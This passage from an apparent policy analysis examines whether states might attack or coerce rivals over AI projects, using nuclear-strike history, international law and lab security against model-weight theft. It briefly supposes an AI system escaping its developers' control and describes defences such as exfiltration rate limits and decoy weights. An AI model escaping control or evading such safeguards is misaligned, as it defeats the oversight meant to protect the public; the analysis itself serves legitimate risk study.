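Scholars still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Defenders of the raid point out that it destroyed the centrepiece of the programme, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Critics such as the political scientists Dan Reiter and Richard Betts reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material, especially with inspectors and French technicians present. They argue that its destruction pushed Saddam Hussein into a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it didn't know where they were, or that they existed.

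Both sides may be partly right. The raid delayed any bomb Iraq could have made with plutonium from Osirak, and it probably hastened the secret work on uranium. Nobody knows which effect was larger, because that depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The critics' account is more worrying for AI, because a developer that lost its largest data centre might also rebuild in secret.

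Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor at al Kibar is a better example of success. The reactor was Syria's only important nuclear site and had not begun operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments complained. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the strike would be militarily easy but refused because he expected severe political consequences from bombing a sovereign country without warning.

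### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

The Stuxnet worm, aimed at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, was an attempt to get some of the benefits of an air strike without a war. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010.

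Within months, Iran replaced the centrifuges that the Stuxnet worm had destroyed at Natanz, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attack killed nobody, but the worm spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz, where anyone could study it. Iranian hackers later disrupted the websites of American banks, which many analysts took to be retaliation. Covert sabotage caused a short delay and limited harm, which is roughly what sceptics of mutual sabotage expect it to do to an AI project.

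In June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran, and on 22 June the United States joined in, attacking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. By the ceasefire on 24 June, the war had killed about a thousand people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. The stated motive was again fear of what a hostile government would do with a bomb, and both attackers were far stronger than Iran.

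Officials disagreed about how long the attack set back Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a few months, the head of the CIA spoke of years, and a Pentagon spokesman settled on about two years. The IAEA's director thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. The attack destroyed a great deal of equipment, but Iran stopped cooperating fully with inspectors afterwards, and they could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

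The 2025 strikes did not end the conflict, and the United States was at war with Iran again the following year. By April 2026 American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets there, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). No nuclear programme has close to 13,000 facilities, so this was a much wider war, and the figure does not measure how long an Iranian bomb was delayed. It does suggest that a conflict over a weapons programme can grow much larger if the attacker still fears the programme after the first attack.

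### What makes an attack more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns across all such cases. Their data cover every instance they identified between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Three factors made this more likely:

- the two states had already fought each other,
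- the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and
- the two had very different foreign policy interests.

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the calculation for the first factor with the original data and code and got the same result as Fuhrmann and Kreps.

Good Authority, a political science site, noted before 2025 that the only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes since 1941 were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, both of which had fought Israel in earlier wars. Iran long seemed to be an exception because it had never fought a direct war with Israel. But the two countries openly exchanged missile fire for the first time in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme a year later, so the case fits the pattern fairly well.

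All three factors would be present if the United States were considering an attack on a Chinese AI project. The two countries fought in Korea, and China is autocratic. If China were considering an attack on an American project, the second factor would be missing, because the United States is not autocratic. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy.

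Fuhrmann and Kreps's most surprising finding is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Fuhrmann's survey of cases seems to contradict this. The United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean facilities, partly because of the likely military consequences. In the 1980s India planned to bomb Kahuta, the Pakistani enrichment plant built from designs A. Q. Khan had stolen, but held back partly for fear of condemnation. One possible explanation is that the data include serious plans as well as attacks, and fears that stop a government at the last minute may not stop it from making the plan. The data also leave out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so the finding can't show that China or the United States would ignore the other's arsenal.

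The autocracy factor comes closest to a fear of recklessness, but the fear is specifically of misuse by a known enemy. Fuhrmann and Kreps find attacks more likely when a state thinks the other side might use its weapons or behave aggressively. Nuclear weapons don't escape and act on their own, so the record contains nothing comparable to loss of control. The nearest thing is a reactor accident, but no state has so far attacked another over a purely shared danger, even a proven one. After Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe in 1986, other reactors of the same design kept running for years, and no government threatened to bomb them.

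### Attacking early or waiting

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks had less effect, because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent, when states are least inclined to attack and international law gives them the least justification.

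Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, offer a reason why states wait before attacking a rival's nuclear programme. In their model, one state can invest in a programme while another monitors it through imperfect intelligence, and the two bargain. Both the programme's progress and the other state's discovery of that progress depend partly on chance. If the two can't agree on a deal, the monitoring state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent, because an earlier attack might start a war over a programme that would never have produced a bomb.

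This can go wrong in two ways. The programme may succeed before the watcher notices, or the watcher may attack a programme that is much less advanced than it looks. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of the second. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The risk of acting too late grows quickly. Suppose a project near completion has a 10% chance each month of succeeding unnoticed. A state that waits three months for better evidence then has a 27% chance of being too late. With a nuclear programme, that means one rival has a bomb. With an AI project, thieves may also have copied the model already, so waiting is more dangerous. But acting early is no easier to justify, and the evidence that an unfinished model will be dangerous is probably weaker than the evidence that a half-built enrichment plant is meant for weapons.

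Better intelligence or sabotage doesn't necessarily help. According to Bas and Coe, as summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a measure that discourages one government from seeking the bomb may encourage another. The same could happen with AI if a country that expected sabotage built its most dangerous systems quickly and in secret.

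### The RAND framework applied to AI

Burdette and Demelash apply the general theory of preventive war to AGI. The four variables that they say shape the pressure to attack roughly correspond to the strike condition, but whether each would account for a danger to everyone is a separate question.

| Variable | What leaders would have to judge | Would it register a shared danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in the balance of power | How large, fast and lasting the rival's gain from AGI would be | No |
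| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | Whether force or sabotage would stop the rival's project | Only as a question of whether an attack would remove the danger |
| Costs of preventive strategies | What retaliation, escalation and lost support would do to the attacker | Only if the attack itself made a catastrophe more likely |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | Whether the rival, once stronger, would attack or make extreme demands | No |

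The framework does not account for the danger of an accident in a friendly country. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the 1950s, because a British bomb was no threat to Americans. If a British lab were about to lose control of a superintelligent system, Americans would have plenty to fear, but the first and last variables would both be close to zero and the framework would show almost no pressure to act.

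Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and rated the probability of war as low. A passage from the later version of their paper, quoted by Clark, helps to explain why. Leaders might gamble on using force if they believed that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without causing a general war that ended just as badly. Both beliefs are hard to hold, especially the second when the rival has nuclear weapons.

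The first belief may be wrong as well. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of being first are easy to overstate, because armies adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a quick victory over a great power. Leaders who agreed would have less reason to strike. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which also draws on nuclear history, finds that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make leaders desperate to stop it, or unwilling to risk a war over a danger they can't measure.

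Expected theft lowers the first variable because it shortens a lead. On this framework alone, poor security at AI labs should therefore make war less likely. The framework leaves out the extra danger from pariah states and terrorists with stolen copies.

Past action against nuclear programmes also fits the framework's finding that an attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most governments that bombed or threatened these programmes already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them.

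Clark concludes from the RAND work that explaining the power of AGI to politicians may make them more willing to attack. That would be a poor reason to keep them ignorant. Leaders who understand only the military advantages have a motive to strike, but understanding the risk of losing control as well would give them a motive to slow their own project and seek an agreement.

### The Gulf data centres

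In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The attacks set a precedent for choosing data centres as targets. Other governments might previously have regarded them as off limits or not thought about them.

Iran was already at war when it made these strikes, and it was hitting the property of an American company in nearby countries that host American forces. Nothing suggests that it was trying to stop someone from training a dangerous model or that it feared falling behind in AI, so the strikes are not a precedent for attacks with those motives. They more closely resemble Iraq's raids in the 1980s on the unfinished Iranian nuclear power station at Bushehr. According to Fuhrmann, those raids were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

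The attacks also provide little evidence of how China or the United States would respond to a strike on a data centre at home. Neither of the host countries has nuclear weapons, and Iran had much less to lose from escalation than a country at peace would. If the attacks mainly lead companies and armies to treat data centres as military targets, data centres may become harder to destroy. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, which would give an attacker less to gain.

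### What the CNAS report recommends

In September 2026 several outlets reported that an American think tank wanted to bomb Chinese data centres. They were referring to *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, had written for CNAS in August.

The nine recommendations in the report's summary do not include bombing. The closest is to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The others include tracking progress towards AGI, opening diplomatic channels with allies and China, and cushioning the effects of AGI on society.

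The strikes described in the press do appear in the body of the report, which discusses them as an option, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. It says American agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, while considering the risk of a general war. Stokes added at an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

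Wilkins's (2026) headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider", but the article opened by describing the idea as bombing the data centres "to smithereens". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) went further and presented the strikes themselves as the recommendation. Planning for an attack is different from proposing one, although the difference might not reassure China much. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

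Stokes's main concern is that China might get AGI first, so the motive is relative power. That is hard to reconcile with the report's finding that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still need to turn it into wealth and military strength. If that takes years, the United States would have time to steal the technology, which the report also recommends. A useful exercise would have players estimate how much of China's advantage espionage could remove before anyone discussed bombing. It would also include a scenario in which the Chinese system was about to escape, since stealing a copy would not help with that.

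### Escalation between nuclear-armed states

There are very few recorded attacks on the nuclear programmes of states that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow considered attacking China in 1969, but neither country attacked. The only such attack in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin.

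A strike on a nuclear-armed state doesn't always bring a nuclear response. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia answered with conventional attacks. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years, and Ukraine could not threaten Russia with nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would begin a war between two countries that could destroy each other.

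In the running example, suppose the only downside of attacking is the chance of a war as bad as the shared catastrophe, with a loss of 200. The state that feared its careful rival's lead stood to gain 20.4 from an attack, so it could accept up to about a 10% chance of war. Once it expected to steal the rival's model, the gain fell to 5.4, and the highest acceptable chance fell below 3%. A government can't learn from history whether the real chance is 1% or 20%, because nobody has tried such an attack.

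AI might also make such a war harder to avoid. Rendall and colleagues note that a secret cyberattack could compromise one side without its knowledge, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win. Governments that feared losing their nuclear forces to a fast attack might let AI systems make launch decisions, much as the Soviet Union partly automated them with its "dead hand" system. A dispute over AI might start in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for the United States and China to fight.

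In the 1980s India and Pakistan each considered bombing the other's nuclear sites, and Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid that India called off at the last minute. To reduce the danger, the two governments agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. Neither has openly attacked a listed site, even when the two countries fought in May 2025. The United States and China would find it harder to make a similar promise about AI projects. India and Pakistan mainly feared each other's weapons, and each could deter their use with its own. A government that expected a foreign lab to lose control of its AI system would have no way to deter that, and the promise would bar it from attacking the lab to prevent it.

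## A rival's weak security as grounds for demands or coercion

A state that fears what thieves will do with a rival's model can do something short of attacking the lab, which is to tell the rival to guard the model better. The weak-security claim gives it a reason: a lab that cannot keep a dangerous model from thieves endangers other countries, so those countries may demand better protection and press for it. The claim needs three premises:

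1. The lab has, or will soon have, a model that thieves could use to do serious harm abroad.
2. The lab's security would probably not keep those thieves out.
3. The lab or its government could fix this at a reasonable cost.

The claim doesn't depend on the rival being ahead, or on its engineers losing control of the model.

In the running example, security that kept out every thief but the great power would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20.4% to 6.9%. A state that would lose 200 in a catastrophe would gain 27 from that improvement, compared with a net gain of 17.5 from attacking the lab before the theft. If the state loses only 1, in diplomatic trouble, by demanding better security, and can still attack if the rival refuses, then making the demand first is better than attacking at once as long as the demand has more than about an 11% chance of success. If there is also a 20% chance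 that the thieves get in while the governments are talking, that threshold rises to about 59%.

### From a request to the use of force

A state can press its complaint in four ways, and they need very different justifications.

| Step | Example | What makes it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asking the rival to keep criminals out of its labs | Nothing special |
| Demand with a threat | Telling the rival to meet a security standard by June or lose access to a market | Carrying out the threat would itself be lawful |
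| Sanction | Refusing visas to the lab's staff or, more severely, suspending a trade treaty | Nothing special for the visas, but a legal excuse for breaking the treaty |
| Force | A missile strike, or a cyberattack that destroys equipment | Self-defence, or authorisation by the UN Security Council |

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as refusing visas. A state may use it in response to a rival's weak security or almost anything else, so the legal doctrines matter mainly for harsher steps.

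### What one lab promises about its weights

Whether a lab's security is weak depends on who is trying to steal from it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic met its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard if it was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". In May 2025, about a week before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state.

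Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to ASL-3 security, but RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most state hacking, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger protections if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, because it fears falling behind if it acts alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that SL5 isn't currently possible. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy does cover insiders and recommends that AI companies guard even against their own chief executives.

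Anthropic promises to protect its models from theft by gangs and terrorists, but not by great powers. A foreign government that mainly fears terrorists should find this somewhat reassuring, although it has to rely largely on the company's word. An outside party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which is a much weaker test than trying to break into its systems.

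One of Anthropic's main defences is a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If the limit were, for example, ten megabits per second, stealing a file the size of Kimi K3 would take nearly 26 days, giving security staff plenty of time to notice.

The known breaches at leading developers involve secrets other than weights. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details of its AI systems, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Chinese hackers have broken into Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. If organisations like these can't keep China out, the premise that a lab could fix its security at a reasonable cost is doubtful when the thief is a great power. The premise is much more plausible when the thieves are criminals.

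### The September accord and its auditors

The American government has left most of the work to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

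- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended,
- an internal team that checks the controls,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

None of these layers includes an explicit duty to protect weights from theft. The companies are supposed to watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks from their models, and ensure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore deals more directly with loss of control than with theft.

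On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The board committees have a softer deadline. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

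Trump called the accord morally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the accord mentions no penalties and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A foreign government might learn in January that all six companies had hired auditors and still not know whether a gang could steal their models. The companies could easily improve the accord by adding the protection of weights to the minimum standards and publishing a summary of the auditors' findings.

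### What international law allows before a theft

No treaty sets a standard for guarding AI models, so a complaining state would have to rely on general rules. One of them comes from an arbitration over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington state. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also specified how the smelter had to monitor and limit its emissions.

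In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the broader rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946, and the court held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn ships.

A government that knows its labs are insecure is somewhat like Albania in the Corfu Channel case, where the court found that Albania must have known about the mines in its waters. But those mines did their damage in Albanian waters, and the smoke in the Trail Smelter case came from the smelter itself, whereas a thief would probably use a stolen model to do damage from somewhere else. Both cases also concerned harm that had already happened. A duty to prevent harm generally requires reasonable care, not a guaranteed result,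 and courts usually find a breach only after the harm has occurred.

A state can break a duty to investigate a risk before the risk causes harm. In 2015 the ICJ ruled that Costa Rica should have studied the environmental effects of a road near its border with Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By analogy, a government might owe other countries an assessment of how easily thieves could steal its labs' models. Before a theft, the duty not to harm other states therefore supports a request for information and a demand for reasonable care.

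Sanctions that break a treaty would normally have to qualify as countermeasures. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that another state has wronged may suspend some of its own obligations to make the wrongdoer comply. It must normally ask for compliance first and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate, avoid force, and end when the wrongdoer complies. A state can't take them against a breach that it only expects. Before a theft happens, a state is therefore mostly limited to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, unless the rival has broken a specific promise to it about security. The White House accord doesn't count as such a promise, because the companies made no promise to other countries.

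A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other measures had failed, and no country protested.

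In 1997, the ICJ rejected Hungary's argument that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project it had agreed on with Czechoslovakia. The court accepted that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to happen, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain and thought it had other ways to respond. The court would probably also reject this argument from a state that fears a theft that may never happen.

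Necessity might excuse a narrow intrusion in an emergency, such as breaking into a foreign server to stop a gang that is copying the weights, but it can't excuse aggression. A state that helped cause the peril can't invoke it either, which is a problem for any country whose own spies are trying to get into the rival's systems.

The classic standard for self-defence before an attack comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival's badly guarded model file falls far short of this standard, because somebody would still have to steal it, get it running and prepare an attack,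 which gives the threatened state time to ask for better security.

Some governments claim a wider right to use force against an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. The United States relied on this doctrine in 2014, when it bombed Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Many states and scholars reject the doctrine, and the ICJ has never endorsed it. Even its supporters require an actual or imminent armed attack by the group, so a government's failure to secure its labs would not be enough. A state could at most invoke it against terrorists who had stolen a model and were about to use it, not against the lab they stole it from.

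Even a state with a valid complaint can break international law if it acts alone to enforce it. After mines exploded in the Corfu Channel, Britain sent minesweepers into Albanian waters to collect evidence. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, although it also held Albania responsible for the explosions.

### What makes a demand work

A lawful demand may still fail. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which is meant to prevent an opponent from doing something, and compellence, which is meant to make it do something. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can keep putting off compliance. The opponent must also know what would satisfy the demand and believe that the pressure will stop once it complies.

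Good enough security is hard to define exactly. Two governments could more easily agree on a list of measures than on whether a lab had reached one of RAND's levels. The list could reasonably start with the controls that Anthropic said in 2024 it was planning, which included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, making that access temporary, planting fake weights to catch intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices.

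Hendrycks and colleagues treat patching known flaws as a manageable technical problem, but countering insiders and preventing ideological leaks as open-ended problems. A demand for better security is more likely to succeed if it focuses on tasks a lab can finish. A demand for SL5, a standard Karnofsky thinks nobody can currently meet, would look like a pretext for coercion.

Governments also can't hold a lab to rules they haven't seen. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered or who could read it. That would make it hard for China to demand that American labs comply with it, or for the United States to offer it as a model for Chinese labs.

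The lab then has to show that it has complied without publishing details that would help attackers. Anthropic described its planned controls only in outline for this reason. Two governments might instead let a security firm that they both trust attack the lab with a criminal gang's methods and report only whether it got in. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail less than 3% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that the lab was not badly exposed. They would be much weaker evidence against a subtler flaw that gave each attempt a 5% chance, because all ten would then fail about 60% of the time.

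The rival's other worry is that the pressure will continue whatever it does. Suppose compliance costs it K and punishment would cost it L. It expects punishment with probability t if it refuses and r if it complies. It does better to comply when

K < (t − r)L

Let K = 5, L = 50 and t = 0.40. If the rival puts r at 0.10, the right-hand side is 15 and it complies. If it suspects that the complaining state really wants to slow it down, and puts r at 0.35, the right-hand side is 2.5 and it refuses. If it expects punishment to be equally likely whether or not it complies, no punishment is severe enough to make it comply. The complaining state therefore has a reason to keep its complaint about security separate from complaints about the rival's progress, and to say publicly which sanctions will end when the lab passes its test.

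A demand for better security has a big advantage over a demand to stop the project because the lab also wants to keep its weights from being stolen. But extra protection can slow research down, and Anthropic has already declined to commit to SL4 unilaterally. If a foreign government pressed a single lab, the lab would probably reply that its competitors must do the same. K would be lower if the demand covered every leading lab, including those in the complaining state, because no lab would fall behind by complying. Improvements might also spread without further pressure. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if the costs are comparable.

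### Who is in a position to complain

The state complaining about a lab's security may be the one most likely to steal from it. The Cipher Brief treats China as the main threat to American labs, and CNAS wants the United States to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. A state that might steal from a lab may even have a selfish reason to want better security there, as long as its own spies can still get in.

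Suppose the complaining state is itself the great-power thief in the running example. It would gain 27 if the lab kept out the pariah state and the terrorists. If the lab also kept out the complaining state's own spies, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 6.9% to 2%, which is worth another 9.8. But the state would lose its stolen copy, q would go back from 0.05 to 0.30, and its expected loss from the rival's power would rise by 25. The state would therefore want the lab to be secure against every thief except its own spies.

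This doesn't refute the claim that the rival's security is weak, because a gang with a stolen model is dangerous no matter who raises the concern. But it does give the rival a reason to refuse inspections that would show spies where the gaps are. Countries with modest intelligence services and no leading labs would be more believable if they made the complaint, though they have less to threaten the rival with. Several of them could make the demand together and let a neutral firm test the rival's security.

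Owners of dangerous things have a duty to guard them, even though thieves are responsible for stealing them. The same duty applies to a developer, which might object that the demand blames it for a crime against it. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, killing four people and contaminating about 250. Both the scavengers who took the source and the clinic's owners who left it there were at fault.

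The developer's objection is much stronger when the thief is a great power. The Cipher Brief argues that companies can't defend themselves against states without their government's help. It recommends that American intelligence agencies warn labs about foreign operations against them, and that a single federal agency support security across the sector. A complaint about weak protection against states should therefore go to the government rather than the company, and it should concern poor precautions rather than the theft itself. If labs expect sanctions whenever they report a theft, they will keep thefts secret, and other countries will lose the chance to prepare.

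A state that lets its own companies publish powerful models also has a weak complaint about a rival's security. Chinese developers give away the weights of models like Kimi K3, so China can't plausibly object that thieves might steal an American model with the same abilities. It could still object if the American model were much better at hacking than anything China had published, but that complaint would lose most of its force once an open model caught up, which has recently taken about half a year. The United States has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its companies also publish models, though less capable ones. The legal argument is weaker too, because if a state may lawfully let a company give a model to everyone, it is hard to see why carelessly letting a thief take the same model would violate other countries' rights.

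### Soviet stockpiles and Pakistan's arsenal

Governments have long worried that thieves might steal another country's nuclear weapons or the material to make them, and have mainly responded by offering help. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left tens of thousands of warheads, mostly in Russia but also in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Many buildings that held bomb material had poor locks and badly paid guards. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a little at a time, and the police caught him only by chance.

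Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to protect these weapons, which it had spent decades preparing to destroy. It bought fences, sensors and safer railway wagons, and helped to dismantle missiles. In 1994 an American team flew nearly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee with the Kazakh government's agreement. Russia accepted the money but kept Americans out of some sensitive sites, and in 2013 it let the main agreement expire.

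Pakistan was a harder case because parts of its security services had ties to militant groups. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan secure its arsenal, partly on equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistan accepted the help but would not show the Americans where its weapons were. It also feared that American locking devices might contain a hidden switch to disable the warheads.

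The United States punished Pakistan for building the bomb, cutting off aid in 1990 and imposing sanctions after its nuclear tests in 1998. It was much gentler about Pakistan's failure to control the technology. After A. Q. Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear technology, Pakistan's president pardoned him, and the United States accepted this. In 2009 it imposed sanctions on Khan, his associates and some companies over his smuggling network, but not on the Pakistani state. This restraint may have had little to do with principle, since the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

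American forces also reportedly planned to seize Pakistan's weapons in an emergency. *The Atlantic* reported in 2011 that Pakistan was so afraid of an American raid that it moved nuclear weapons through ordinary traffic in lightly defended vans to keep the United States from tracking them. If so, the threat of force made the weapons easier for terrorists to steal.

The United States could help Russia and Pakistan secure their nuclear arsenals without giving anything up, because it had a huge arsenal of its own and did not rely on stealing theirs. A state that relies on copying its rival's AI models would lose out if the rival's security improved, so it has less reason to offer similar help.

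## Great-power cooperation to keep stolen models from non-state groups

A state that copies its rival's models has little reason to help the rival keep spies out, but it may be glad to help keep out criminals and terrorists. In the running example, the criminal or terrorist group's copy raised the chance of a catastrophe from 11.6% to 20.4%. A state that would lose 200 in a catastrophe gains 17.7 if the group never gets a copy, and so does its rival. Neither loses any relative power, because a group with a few rented servers can't compete with a great power.

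In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to each other as they are now, so even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade one. He thinks the main threat may come from individuals and small groups that use AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If he is right, the United States and China have more to fear from terrorists getting a copy of a model than from each other's progress.

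Neither the United States nor China can keep a stolen model from terrorists alone. Suppose Chinese spies have copied an American model, and a terrorist group has a 20% chance of getting it from the American lab and a separate 20% chance of getting it from the Chinese agency. Its overall chance is 36%. If only the American lab improves its security enough to cut its risk to 2%, the overall chance is still about 22%. If both do, it is about 4%.

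Something like this has already happened with hacking tools. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later North Korean hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that disabled computers in about 150 countries, including at British hospitals, Chinese universities and Russia's interior ministry. Many analysts suspected Russia of the leak, which would mean that its own operation ended up harming it.

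### Groups that threaten only one side

The common interest is weaker when a group is hostile to only one great power. China has long blamed attacks on the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group. In 2020 the United States removed the group from one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that it still existed. The two governments would probably never agree on a list of groups to keep models from, but they could more easily agree to act against anyone who held a stolen model without a government's authority, whatever their cause.

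How much the other power should worry also depends on the weapon. A contagious pathogen released in one country would soon reach the other, whereas a cyberattack might stay within the target's networks. The two powers therefore have more reason to cooperate against biological misuse than against hacking, although the evidence that models enable biological misuse is weaker.

A state might even want a friendly group to have a dangerous model. In 1986 the CIA began giving Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops, and in the 1990s it spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy back the leftover missiles. A buyback would not work for model weights, because the group could keep a copy. It would be safer for the state to keep the weights at home and give the group an account that the state can close. An agreement to stop weights from spreading would do little to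 prevent attacks carried out through such an account.

The most common problem is likely to be a state that tolerates thieves. Ransomware gangs in Russia have operated with little interference as long as they avoided Russian targets, and some of their programs shut down if the computer's language was set to Russian. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of one gang, REvil, and said it was acting at America's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. A government that could arrest hackers at any time may wait until it wants something from another country in return.

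China's case is less clear. In 2021 the United States and its allies accused China's Ministry of State Security of using contract hackers who also robbed companies for their own profit. China denied the accusation. If such a contractor stole a model for the ministry and kept a copy, the ministry would have good reason to want the copy back. But it would have to admit to the theft to ask for American help.

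### How shared risks change Root's game

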